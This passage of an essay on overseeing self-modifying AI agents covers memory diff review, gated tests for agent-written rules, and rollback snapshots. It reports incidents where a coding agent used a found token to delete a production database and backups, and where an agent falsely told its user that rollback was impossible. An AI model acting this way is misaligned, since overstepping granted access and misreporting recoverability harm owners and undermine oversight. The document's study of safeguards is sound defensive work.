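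*An Alarm Clock and an Acceptance Check Can Maintain a Codebase*, an essay about the experiment, says that the merged changes had passed both Claude's automated code review and review by a person. The essay also points out that the 46% merge rate doesn't measure how often Claude was right. The other 208 proposals may have been wrong, duplicated, out of date or still waiting. Judging the review would require at least three more numbers: how many proposals staff rejected as faulty, how many merged changes later caused trouble, and how long the reviews took.

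When one kind of proposal kept falling short, Cherny's team had Claude adjust the routine that produced it and watched the results over the next few days. This saves reviewers from correcting the same mistake repeatedly. But an edit to a routine affects every later proposal it produces, so it deserves at least as much attention as any single repair. For the same reason, the sample approval ends when anyone changes the prompt.

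Cherny's next aim was to make such mechanical changes easier to merge. In Fortune (2026), Cherny describes review as the new bottleneck now that Claude writes code so quickly. Other companies report something similar. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review time increased more than fivefold. According to 新智元's summary of the same data, the number of changes merged without review rose by 31%.

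Careful reviewers miss faults too. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports Anthropic's finding that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all the bugs behind these incidents, but the sample excludes the bugs they caught in review, because those never caused incidents.

Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team still has people review critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". An agent's owner could similarly have people review changes to standing instructions and use automated review for notes about, say, a customer's preferred delivery time.

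### What a text comparison reveals

A reviewer of rewritten memory will usually look at a diff, a text comparison that marks the lines a run removed and added. Owners can make one if they still have the old version. Anthropic lets developers check the output of its Dreams service this way before an agent uses it.

A comparison of the two versions of the memory shows changes in wording clearly, but it does not include the events the memory describes.

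| Change | What the comparison shows | What the reviewer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Asked for a $400 refund" becomes "Refund of $400 approved" | The new status | Whether the supervisor approved it |
| "Ask before any payment" becomes "Ask before any large payment" | The weaker rule | Whether the owner wanted this |
| Two notes about a customer's address become one | Two lines removed, one added | Which address is current |
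| The run moves an entry to another section | One line removed, one added | Whether the wording is identical |
| The run adds ten lines at the top of a full index | Ten new lines | Which old entries no longer load |
| The run leaves an outdated entry alone | Nothing | That the entry exists and is wrong |

If a routine adds ten lines at the top of an index that already fills Claude Code's 200-line limit, the agent no longer loads the last ten lines. Reviewers can easily miss this because those lines are still in the file, so a standard comparison shows them as unchanged. A better tool would compare what the agent loads before and after the run.

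Outdated entries that a run leaves alone are a bigger gap. The comparison shows only what changed, so it can't reveal a contradiction that the routine failed to fix or an important fact from yesterday's conversations that it never saved. To find those, a reviewer has to start from the conversations and work out what the memory should contain.

Gradual changes are also hard to notice. Many of the rewrites that let desk-lamp advice take over an agent's memory might have looked reasonable next to the previous version, so a reviewer should sometimes compare the current memory with the last version a person read in full.

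Even an accurate, complete comparison doesn't show the reviewer how the agent will behave. A new entry may be true and still cause mistakes if the agent applies a lesson from one customer to all the others. The reviewer can guess from the wording whether this will happen, but it is better to test a copy of the agent on a few typical requests.

Software can make the reviewer's job easier by matching moved entries so that they don't look like deletions, putting each merged entry beside the notes it came from, and showing the source passage next to any new claim. The source passage probably helps most, because without it the reviewer can judge only whether a claim sounds plausible, and one like "Refund of $400 approved" can sound plausible even if it is false.

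### What review costs per run

The times below are rough estimates, since it isn't clear how long people take to review an agent's memory. A memory index at Claude Code's 25-kilobyte limit holds about 4,000 words and would take around 17 minutes to read in full. If a nightly run changes 20 entries, comparing the old and new versions at 30 seconds per entry would take 10 minutes. Looking up the source of each change, at two minutes each, would add 40 minutes.

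| Review of every nightly run | Time per run | Cost per run at $50 an hour | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the comparison | 10 minutes | $8 | 61 hours |
| Read it and check every source | 50 minutes | $42 | 304 hours |
| Read and check only two serious changes | 5 minutes | $4 | 30 hours |

Review by a model also takes time and money. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's automated code review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 per change, and a person still has to approve the result. Reviewing a memory comparison should cost less because it is shorter than many code changes.

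A review is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of a fault multiplied by the share of faults the reviewer catches and the average loss from a fault. If each run has a 1% chance of a fault and a quick reader catches 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, a 10-minute review is worthwhile only when a fault would cost more than about $6,100. If checking every source raises the share caught to 80%, which is only a guess, a 50-minute review is worthwhile above about $5,200. On these figures, the slow review is slightly better value than the quick one. Both are well worth doing before a purge that could destroy $50,000 worth of records, but not before a merge that would cost $5 if it went wrong.

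Review also causes delay. If a routine works on a copy, the agent can keep using its old memory until someone approves the new one, and for most notes a day or two makes little difference. The owner still needs a rule for when nobody answers, such as while the reviewer is on holiday. If the system approves changes automatically after 48 hours, the riskiest ones go through when nobody is watching. The safer default is to keep the old entries, let pre-approved changes continue, and hold the rest until the owner returns.

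## Automated tests before a change is kept

Owners can read only a small share of what a nightly routine changes, so automated tests have to screen the rest. The agent may propose a change to its own state, but a check it cannot edit determines whether the change is kept. A simple test, such as OpenClaw's 25% limit, counts memory entries without evaluating their content. A more thorough test runs the agent with the proposed change and measures whether its work gets better or worse. This is difficult because an agent can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next with the same memory.

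### Replaying old sessions under a new rule

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested agents that write rules for themselves. The agent can write rules and look them up, but none of its tools can change the scoring system, the saved test cases or the record of decisions. The process has four steps:

1. After each turn, a scoring service rates the agent's progress and coherence from 0 to 1. The Harness looks for a drop of more than 0.15 below the session's best score, or ten turns without progress while the best score is still under 0.5. It then scores the agent's latest tool calls. If something is wrong there too, it saves the session as a failure case.
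2. The Harness leaves a notice in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. The agent reads the notice, examines the turn that went wrong and proposes a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action". The rule takes effect provisionally, because a rule that isn't in force can't be tested.
4. The Harness replays up to three failure cases of the same kind and up to two protected cases with the rule in force, and scores them again.

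It keeps the rule only if both of these conditions hold:

- The score that the rule is supposed to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure case.
- No score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

A protected case is a saved session together with the scores that were good at the time. The Harness saves only sessions in which it found a failure, so the protected cases are the parts of those sessions that went well. A task the agent has always done perfectly never enters the collection, so a new rule could ruin the agent's performance on that task without failing the test.

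When replay isn't possible, the Harness runs a forward trial over the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 5 percentage points. If there is no history to compare with, it sets the earlier failure rate to 100%. The forward trial includes no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere.

A useless rule can seem to work in either test. If a failure occurs half the time regardless of the rules, the chance that at least one of three sessions goes well is 87.5%. One good session is enough to satisfy the improvement condition in a replay, or to pass a forward trial with no history. The Harness compares each replay with the originally saved score. It would be better to compare it with a second replay without the rule, which would show how often the agent succeeds anyway.

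### Rules that fixed one thing and broke another

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks: simulated phone apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the Harness kept 1,244 of them, deciding some cases by replay.

| Result of replay | Rules |
|---|---|
| Kept | 420 |
| Rejected for damaging something that had worked, despite fixing the original failure | 211 |
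| Rejected for not fixing the original failure | 172 |

Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) would have passed a test that checked only the original failure. They would have made up a third of the rules kept by that test. Some of them did large damage, including a drop of 0.60 in a task-completion score.

This is the study's most useful finding, and it holds even if the Harness didn't improve the agents overall. The true number could be higher or lower. With at most two protected cases per round, the test must have missed some damage. But some of the 211 rules were probably harmless. Five sessions scored on four measures give a rule 20 chances to fail, and if each score had a 2% chance of dropping that far by luck, a harmless rule would fail about a third of the time. The protected scores also started high, so they had more room to fall than to rise.

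Many of the rules never went through replay. Replay decided about 800 of the 2,306 cases, and the paper attributes the rest to the forward trial, including about two-thirds of the rules kept. A separate count of validation events gives replay a larger share, between 58% and 92% in the runs that could use it. Replay was impossible for the command-line tasks because it required rebuilding the task's environment for each rule. All 70 rules that agents proposed for these tasks passed the forward trial.

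### Whether the agents improved

Agents with the Harness had a higher average task-completion score than agents without it in all 16 comparisons. Most of the gains were small, and only two of the confidence intervals exclude zero. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the phone-app tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701 on the shop tasks. Gains in every comparison would still be surprising if the Harness did nothing, so it probably has a small real benefit.

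The benefit may not come from testing the rules. The agents without the Harness also had no notices or rules, and a notice in the middle of a session might help by itself. The researchers say the main missing comparison is with agents that kept every rule they wrote. The researchers also ran each comparison with a single random seed, although an early rule can affect everything the agent learns later.

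Total spending rose from $177 to $304. The paper reports that running time rose 1.7 to 7 times, but its table includes a rise from 20 to 175 seconds per attempt, which is nearly nine times. Most of the delay came from waiting for scores after every turn. That would annoy a customer in a live chat but matter much less for a routine that runs at 3 a.m.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared tested with untested additions, using an agent that wrote new skills in each of five rounds of command-line tasks. One version of the agent kept every skill. In the other, a skill had to pass a format check, a replay of 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, and a review by a language model. A further test then checked which of the remaining skills worked well together.

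| Round | Skills, untested | Success | Skills, tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

The final gap of 22 points amounts to 11 of 50 tasks, and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The agent had also learned its skills from these tasks. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, the tested skills led by only 3.5 points, 69.0% to 65.5%. Testing seems to help, but probably by less than the results in the table would imply.

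### Seventy rules that had each passed

In one of the Harness runs, GPT-5.6 Luna got worse at the phone-app tasks as it collected more approved rules, even though every rule had passed its own test. In the first quarter of the run, it had an average of 13 active rules and scored 0.017 higher than the same model without the Harness. The lead shrank to 0.009 in the second quarter and 0.006 in the third. In the last quarter, it had 70 rules and scored 0.016 lower than the model without the Harness.

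Tayebati and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the decline, but their data can't distinguish between them. A large set of rules may compete for the model's attention, since the text it had to read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the model without the Harness. Alternatively, rules that are sensible individually may conflict with each other. The decline resembles the damage from repeatedly consolidating memory, although here nobody rewrote the old entries.

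The Harness has a second test meant for this problem, which replays the collection of saved cases under all the current rules and fails if any score has dropped by 0.05 or more. But the collection contains only sessions that had gone wrong, while the decline was spread across ordinary tasks. The average loss was also well below 0.05. And in a replay, the agent may not look up the same rules as it does during live work.

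One declining run is weak evidence that large rule sets are harmful. Only five runs had detailed enough data, and three of them improved over time. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 to 47 rules on the same phone-app tasks and stayed ahead throughout. The decline has a p-value of 0.02, but with five runs there is about a 10% chance that at least one would look that unusual by luck.

An operator can still take simple precautions. One is to limit the number of active rules, which the Harness did not do. Another is to admit a rule only if the whole set works better with it than without it. When Shang and colleagues removed this check, their agent ended with 58 skills instead of 37, and its success rate fell from 72% to 64%. That drop amounts to only four tasks, but it suggests that the check helps.

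### A stricter test on fresh cases

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a more demanding procedure called Evidence-Governed Evolution. It first freezes the proposed change so that no one, including the agent, can alter it once testing begins. The tester draws the test cases only after the freeze. If the agent sees the results and revises its proposal, the revised version needs new cases.

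Fresh cases matter because an agent can fit a change to cases it has already seen. The Harness replays the failure that prompted the rule, so a rule that only recorded the answer to that task could pass without helping on the next task of the same kind.

The procedure also checks the evaluator that scores the agent's work. In the shop example, the support agent's memory routine turned a request for a $400 refund into an approved refund. A model that judges how well the agent settles customers' requests might score it higher after the rewrite, because the customer got the money. Calibration compares the evaluator's scores with a more reliable reference, such as the supervisor's decisions, on a separate sample of cases, and subtracts any overscoring from the result. Lonkar would repeat this for every candidate, since a change in the agent's style can affect how an evaluator scores it.

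In one simulation, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10 and the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25. Without calibration, the test accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each, while with calibration it accepted none. But in another simulation, the evaluator was much less biased on the calibration cases than on the test cases, and the calibrated test accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. Similarly, a shop that calibrated its evaluator only on delivery questions could accept an update that makes its agent worse at answering refund questions.

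Protected capabilities are things, chosen in advance, that the agent must continue to do well. Lonkar compares the agent's performance on them with that of a fixed reference version. Keeping the reference fixed prevents small losses from adding up over many updates, as the 15% limit does in the shop's sample approval. Replacing the reference version requires a separate test.

To pass, a proposed change must improve at least one main objective by a set margin and keep every protected capability within its tolerance. It must also pass all mandatory checks, such as limits on permissions, and a high score can't make up for failing one. A change that passes gets only limited live use before it becomes permanent.

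Lonkar didn't test any of this on a real agent. The simulations confirm that the mathematics behaves as intended when its assumptions hold, but they provide no evidence that an agent governed this way would work better than one governed by a simpler test.

### Why a difference of 0.05 can take 2,400 cases

An operator can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same case, score each from 0 to 1, and subtract the old score from the new one. This gives a paired difference between −1 and 1, and the average over many cases estimates the effect of the change. The operator wants to know how much chance could have inflated that average.

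Hoeffding's inequality answers this for independent cases without any assumption about how the differences are distributed. With *n* cases, the operator can be 95% confident that the true average is no lower than the observed average minus

√(2 ln(1/0.05) / *n*)

Setting this margin to 0.05 gives *n* = 2 × 2.996 / 0.0025, or about 2,400 cases.

With the Harness's maximum of five replays, the margin is 1.09. Even if the new rule turned five complete failures into five complete successes, the lower bound would be −0.09, so the calculation still couldn't rule out harm. The Harness's own 0.05 margin is a cutoff for individual replays and doesn't rule out harm on average.

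2,400 cases are enough only if the observed average comes out above 0.05. If the true improvement is exactly 0.05, this happens about half the time. Lonkar's full procedure needs far more cases because it also has to calibrate the evaluator and allow for repeated attempts. If 20 useless updates each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, so the procedure gets stricter with each candidate. In an example with three tests and a difference of 0.10 to detect, the first update needs 84,564 cases per test and the hundredth needs 231,929.

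Few operators could run 2,400 test cases, and most don't need to. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions' scores differ by −1 or 1 on every test case. If the versions get the same score on 91% of cases, a standard approximation reduces the number needed to about 100. *TAME* (2026) compares margins of different sizes in simulated improvement loops. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality was 10 to 20 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the average). With a margin of just two standard errors, performance fell noticeably below an earlier level in at most 5% of runs.

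Overly strict tests can also block improvement. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), with 200 test cases, a gate based on Hoeffding's inequality accepted only three updates across all runs and a related gate accepted none, so scores didn't improve in most settings. Accepting every update that scored higher gave a false-acceptance rate above 30% in every setting.

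### What a small operator can do

In a simpler test, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same cases, ignores ties, and counts how many cases got better and how many got worse. If the change made no difference, each remaining case would be equally likely to go either way. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this test for changes to an agent's skills. Eight cases better and none worse is convincing, but five better and three worse is not. The table gives the smallest convincing result at the usual 5% level.

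| Cases that got worse | Cases that have to get better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 |

The SAGE gate also limits how many solved cases an edit may break. With DeepSeek-V4 on a set of questions about office documents, edits accepted for a higher average score broke 42.8% of the cases the agent had already solved, while edits that passed SAGE broke none. Across 20 combinations of models and tasks, SAGE reduced this damage in 19 and matched the average-score test in the other.

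Counting cases doesn't measure the size of an improvement. A small operator who uses the same cases for every update will also eventually accept some updates that passed by luck. Replacing some of the cases each month would help. Testing a week's changes together would also reduce the chances of a lucky pass, because there would be fewer tests, but the operator would have to split up any batch that failed.

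Finding enough test cases is often harder than paying to run them. The agents without the Harness cost roughly 3 cents per attempt, so running both versions on 2,400 similar cases would cost about $160. A shop with 20 customer conversations a day would need four months to collect that many, and somebody would have to know the right outcome of each. Sixty cases would take three days to collect and cost about $4 to run.

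Those 60 cases should include many tasks the agent already does well, which the Harness's collection leaves out. *ESCROW* (2026) sets a minimum success rate for each category of task. Each time, it checks recent cases and a different sample from a larger pool, so the tests gradually cover more of the pool. The shop could do the same, with refunds, deliveries and complaints as its categories.

Some failures should block a change even if they happen only once. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test for changes to the instructions of Kicker, a personal health assistant. The test uses 16 development cases and at least five runs of each version. A confirmed failure in a case about unauthorised disclosure blocks the update, even if a later repair seems to fix it. The test rejected 20 of 21 attempted updates, which is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had deliberately written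 both of the underlying edits to be risky.

In a separate experiment with one of these edits, the assistant broke the rules in 9 of 84 simulated attacks. An automatically repaired version never broke them, and neither did a version with a broad handwritten rule about who can authorise what. A small operator should therefore probably try writing a clear rule before building a system to discover one. But zero violations in 84 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5%, so the rule shouldn't be the only protection for anything serious.

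Replaying old tasks works better for testing rules and skills than for testing facts, because facts can change after the tasks were recorded. For example, last month's conversations can't be used to check whether a customer moved house yesterday. For facts, the test can be ordinary code that checks the source, such as code that confirms every refund marked as approved in memory is also approved in the shop's database.

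### Tests for a narrower kind of change

Testing is easier if the agent can propose only a few kinds of change. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo et al., 2026) stores an agent's procedures as structured steps with conditions. When a hotel booking fails because a company card doesn't work on certain dates, a language model can propose a new condition for the booking step, but only in a fixed format. Software scores the proposal and can veto it for breaking a rule or affecting too much else. It then tries the change in up to eight isolated runs, and at least 80% of them must normally succeed.

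In tests with a recurring fault, ANNEAL's repairs eliminated the fault from later tasks, while agents that only worked around it kept running into it. But ANNEAL accepted all of the roughly 14 repairs proposed in its main runs, so those runs don't show whether its checks would catch a bad repair.

A smaller test is more informative about the checks. A shop's ordering system changed how it verified logins, and the agent proposed the correct repair. Because the repair affected security, ANNEAL sent it to a person on all six tasks, and all six failed during the wait. With the checks off, the agent made the repair on the first task and completed all six. Sending login changes to a person is still sensible, but tasks can fail during the delay if nobody is available.

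### The gate is software too

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of Facebook's internal network disconnected all the company's data centres. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to prevent this kind of mistake, but a bug in the tool kept it from stopping the command (Facebook, 2021).

Another automatic check then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers are designed to withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, since this usually means their own connection is faulty. This time every location lost contact, so all the DNS servers withdrew, and nobody outside could find Facebook's servers. Engineers couldn't connect remotely, and many of their internal tools had stopped working. They had to go to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down.

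The Harness also had faults. During development, the scoring models marked agents down for using the Harness's tools to read notices and rules. This error appeared in 14% of sampled explanations and produced 31 unjustified scores of zero. New instructions to the scoring models cut the share to 0.17%. In the airline tasks, the researchers had set the length of replays in agent turns, but the benchmark counted individual messages, so many replays ended before they reached the behaviour that the rule was supposed to change.

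If the Harness can't get a clear result from replay after three attempts, it uses the forward trial, which is easier to pass. A broken replay system can therefore make it easier for a bad rule to pass. It would be safer to keep the old rules and alert the owner.

Owners can also test the gate by giving it changes it should reject. For the shop's agent, these could include a memory file with half its entries missing, a refund marked as approved that isn't in the database, and an instruction file without the rule about payments. The owner should run these tests on a copy of the agent after every update to the gate, and perhaps once a month otherwise. The tests should also include a few harmless changes, because a gate that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of bad ones.

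## Rollback

Some bad changes will pass every test, so an owner also needs a way to undo them. Suppose the shop's memory routine has turned a requested refund into an approved one, and the agent has paid the customer $400. The shop has several possible responses:

- Rollback here means restoring the memory file from before the run.
- Fixing forward means making a new correction to the current state. The shop would edit the false entry and leave the rest of the file alone.
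- Compensation is a new action that offsets an old one, such as asking the customer to return the money.

The shop has to compensate for the payment whether it rolls the memory back or fixes it forward. Fixing forward is simpler if one entry is wrong and the shop knows which. Rollback is better if nobody knows how many entries the run damaged, because restoring a file takes seconds and finding every error could take days.

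A backup that has never been restored may not work. GitLab didn't discover that its backups had been failing until it needed one. Research on agents has also mostly neglected recovery. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

A dependable rollback has four requirements:

1. A snapshot, which is a copy of the state at one moment, exists from before the change.
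2. The maintenance routine can't alter or delete the snapshot.
3. The snapshot covers everything the change influenced, as well as the file that the routine edited.
4. Someone has tested the snapshot by restoring it.

### Restoring one file but not the behaviour

Tallam tested the effect of restoring an agent's self-description file but not its memory. The original file described a careful agent that was open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with a description of a concise, decisive agent. The agent then received several requests from a team that wanted fast answers with few caveats, and decided which to save in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original file and left the memory unchanged.

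The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, answered five workplace questions in each of four conditions. One question was about a security patch that might break a customer's system. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 on how decisive their style was and on how well they matched the file in force at the time.

| Condition | File | Memory of the requests | Decisive style | Match with the file |
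|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| File restored | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit and the memory together raised the style score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration. On the other measures of behaviour, the share that remained ranged from 65% for a preference for immediate action to 94% for thoroughness.

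The experiment used one family of models, a model as judge, and only five tasks, which Tallam wrote by hand. The scale also stopped at 7, so if the real peak was higher, less than 68% of the shift remained.

The content of the memory matters even more for interpreting the result, because the team had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent that stayed decisive was therefore partly doing what its users wanted. Tallam didn't test an agent that kept the careful file throughout and received the same requests. If such an agent also scored 5.4, the stored requests would explain the whole remaining shift, and the edited file would have had no lasting effect of its own.

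A later pilot by Tallam used two model families and ten tasks. Instead of using a judge, it measured how far the meaning of each answer was from the baseline answer. After the file was restored, answers were still about 80% as far from the baseline as before. But the memory held 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, and the edit alone had moved the answers about as far. Adding any text to the prompt might have had a similar effect. The pilot didn't test restoring the file and clearing the memory together, so it can't show that memory was the cause.

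Restoring an agent's instruction file but not its memory can leave the agent with conflicting guidance. An owner should take snapshots of the instruction file, memory, skills, settings and scheduled jobs at the same time, and restore together any that affect each other. If the agent will continue the same session, the owner should save and restore conversation summaries too.

### The backups that went with the database

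On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on an assigned task in a test environment, so this was not self-maintenance.

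The agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the live database with a single request, which took nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, then spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers were arriving to collect cars.

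Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular uses. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious, and the one the agent used had access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but the agent had used an older API that deleted it immediately and made the backups "look unavailable".

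But Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups, and it recovered all the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that this took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. By then PocketOS had been without its data for more than 30 hours. Railway has since added the 48-hour wait to the programming interface, and it now delays deleting backups as well.

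The agent's token allowed it to delete the database and the backups beside it, but not the copy at the other site. Crane didn't know about that copy, so he couldn't plan to restore from it. An agent's owner should find out in advance which copy to restore and who can restore it.

### Testing the way back

Rollback can fail even when the backups are intact. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, a thread on Railway's support forum, describes one such case. Every time the customer tried to restore a backup, the system created a volume that never connected to the database, then deleted it. Staff locked the backups to protect them and asked the customer to stop trying to restore them.

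Another customer had deleted data from inside a database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. A reply in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* explains that Railway's safeguard is for deleted volumes. The customer's volume still existed, so the safeguard did not apply. A trial run of each kind of loss would have revealed both problems without putting real data at risk.

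Agents are unreliable judges of what an owner can recover. The blogger Vanlightly recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's database and told him that rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back.

Testing the rollback of an agent's memory could take less than an hour a month. The owner restores an old snapshot to a copy of the agent that has no access to email or payments, then asks it questions whose correct answers on the snapshot's date are known. The owner should also note how long the restoration took and whether it needed a password that only one person has.

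### A fault found on day ten

Suppose a harness saves a snapshot of an agent's memory at 3 a.m. each day, just before the nightly routine, and keeps each snapshot for seven days. On day 0, the routine damages 20 entries. The owner notices on day 10.

| Day | What happens | Snapshots left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness saves a clean snapshot, then the routine damages the memory | Day 0 and earlier, all clean |
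| 7 | The harness deletes the snapshot from day 0 | Days 1 to 7, all damaged |
| 10 | The owner finds the fault | Days 4 to 10, all damaged |

The owner has seven snapshots and can't use any of them, because the last clean one disappeared three days earlier. Retention therefore has to exceed detection time. More exactly, the retention period *R* has to satisfy

*R* > *g* + *d* + *r*

where *g* is the time between the last clean snapshot and the fault, *d* is the time from the fault to its discovery, and *r* is the time the owner then needs to trace the cause and secure the snapshot. Here *g* is a few minutes and *d* is ten days. If tracing takes two days, the harness has to keep snapshots for more than 12 days. With weekly snapshots, *g* could be as long as seven days, so the owner would need more than 19.

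Detection time also varies from fault to fault, so the average is a poor basis for choosing *R*. Suppose faults take ten days to find on average, and an undiscovered fault has the same chance of being found each day. The share found within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10). Seven days of snapshots would cover about 50% of faults, 30 days 95%, and 46 days 99%, before allowing for *r*. Real records probably understate detection time, because they leave out faults that nobody has found yet.

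Owners can keep fewer of the older copies. Railway's *Backups* describes a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. An owner following it would hold about a dozen copies at a time, compared with 89 if they kept daily copies for the whole period. On day 10 of the example, the owner would still have a clean weekly copy, though it could predate the fault by up to a week. Memory files are so small that an owner can keep every nightly copy for a year. Thinning out old copies makes more sense for transcripts and project files.

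Anyone who suspects a fault should immediately stop the automatic deletion of snapshots. This takes very few resources, and *r* then no longer matters.

### Keeping ten days of good memories

With 30 days of snapshots, the owner could restore the memory from day 0, but this would also remove everything the agent had learned since. If the agent has added 50 correct entries in ten days, restoring that snapshot would repair 20 entries but delete those 50.

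Undoing only the bad run avoids most of this loss:

1. Pause the routine, so that it can't repeat the damage that night, and save the current memory.
2. Compare the memory from just before the bad run with the memory from just after it, and list the entries that the run changed.
3. Put the old text back for those entries, unless a later record contains newer information.
4. Find later entries that drew on the damaged ones, and check them against the transcripts.
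5. Keep everything else.

Step 2 is easier if the harness also saves a snapshot immediately after each run. Otherwise the next snapshot mixes the run's changes with a day of ordinary notes.

Step 4 is the hardest. Deleting a faulty memory leaves any conclusions the agent drew from it in place. The repair method from Wang and colleagues traces these conclusions and keeps any that at least one trusted source outside the affected material also supports. This preserved every good memory in their main test. But the check is lenient, since a travel plan with a destination and a budget can pass even if the trusted source supports only the destination. An alternative that used a language model to decide what to repair corrected the immediate answer somewhat less often, in 77.3% of cases. However, it redid more of the work, and the failure came back only 12.1% of the time, less than half as often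 as with the first method. An owner who cares more about long-term reliability than about the immediate answer might prefer the alternative.

A conclusion can still be right after a fact behind it is corrected. If the shop corrects a customer's street but the city stays the same, the note about which depot delivers there still holds. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) distinguishes entries that a correction makes wrong from those that are derived from the corrected fact but remain valid. In its tests, agents that recorded this distinction had to re-derive 44% to 57% fewer conclusions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

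Records of where entries came from are useful even without such a method. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 malicious entries in an agent's memory and compared seven ways of recovering. Removing every entry that came from an untrusted source worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. A scanner that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the false entries sounded plausible. A maintenance run is a trusted source even when it is faulty, so to undo its changes the harness would also have to label each entry with the run that last changed it.

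*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of returning an agent to an earlier state: restoring its memory, and the seemingly easier option of leaving the memory alone and telling the agent to ignore everything after a certain date. On questions about the earlier state, three small models scored between 31.3% and 38.5% with restored memory, and between 13.5% and 20.6% with the full history and the instruction. Some of the difference may come from having less text to read after restoration, but the instruction clearly didn't replace restoring the memory.

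Su and colleagues also let users describe the version they wanted in ordinary language, such as going back to before a certain trip. Their system chose exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time on one set of conversations and 33.4% on another. Because a rollback deletes all later versions, a wrong choice could delete the one the user wanted. An owner should pick a snapshot from a dated list, look at the differences, and save the current state before restoring.

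### What should stay out of the rollback

A restored agent doesn't remember what it did after the snapshot. If the shop goes back to Monday's memory, the $400 refund looks unpaid again, and the agent could pay the customer a second time if the supervisor approves it. *Always-On Agents* describes this risk, which arises because an outside service receives a request as new when an agent resumes from a saved point and generates it again. The shop therefore needs a separate record of payments and sent messages that rollbacks don't change, and the payment tool should check that record before sending money.

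Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back personal details that a customer had asked the shop to erase, or a permission that the owner had withdrawn. The owner should keep a list of erasures and withdrawn permissions and reapply it after every restoration. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a tool that removes the content of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when. With this tool, the shop can erase a customer's details from the history before anyone restores them.

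### A separate copy or a checkpoint

Anthropic's Dreams service protects the old state by working on a copy. Hermes lets the agent change the live files but can save a snapshot of the project, which it calls a checkpoint, just before the change.

Dreams needs no separate snapshot step, which could fail, because the old store is the snapshot. To roll back, the developer attaches the old store to the agent's next session. The developer still has to guard against two problems. The new store begins as a clone of the old one, so notes that the agent saves to the old store while the job is running will probably be missing from the new one. *Using agent memory* also suggests archiving or deleting the original after switching. Deleting it makes rollback impossible. Archiving it is permanent and prevents new sessions from using it, so to roll back, the developer would have to copy its contents into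 another store. It would be better to keep the original for as long as the retention rule requires.

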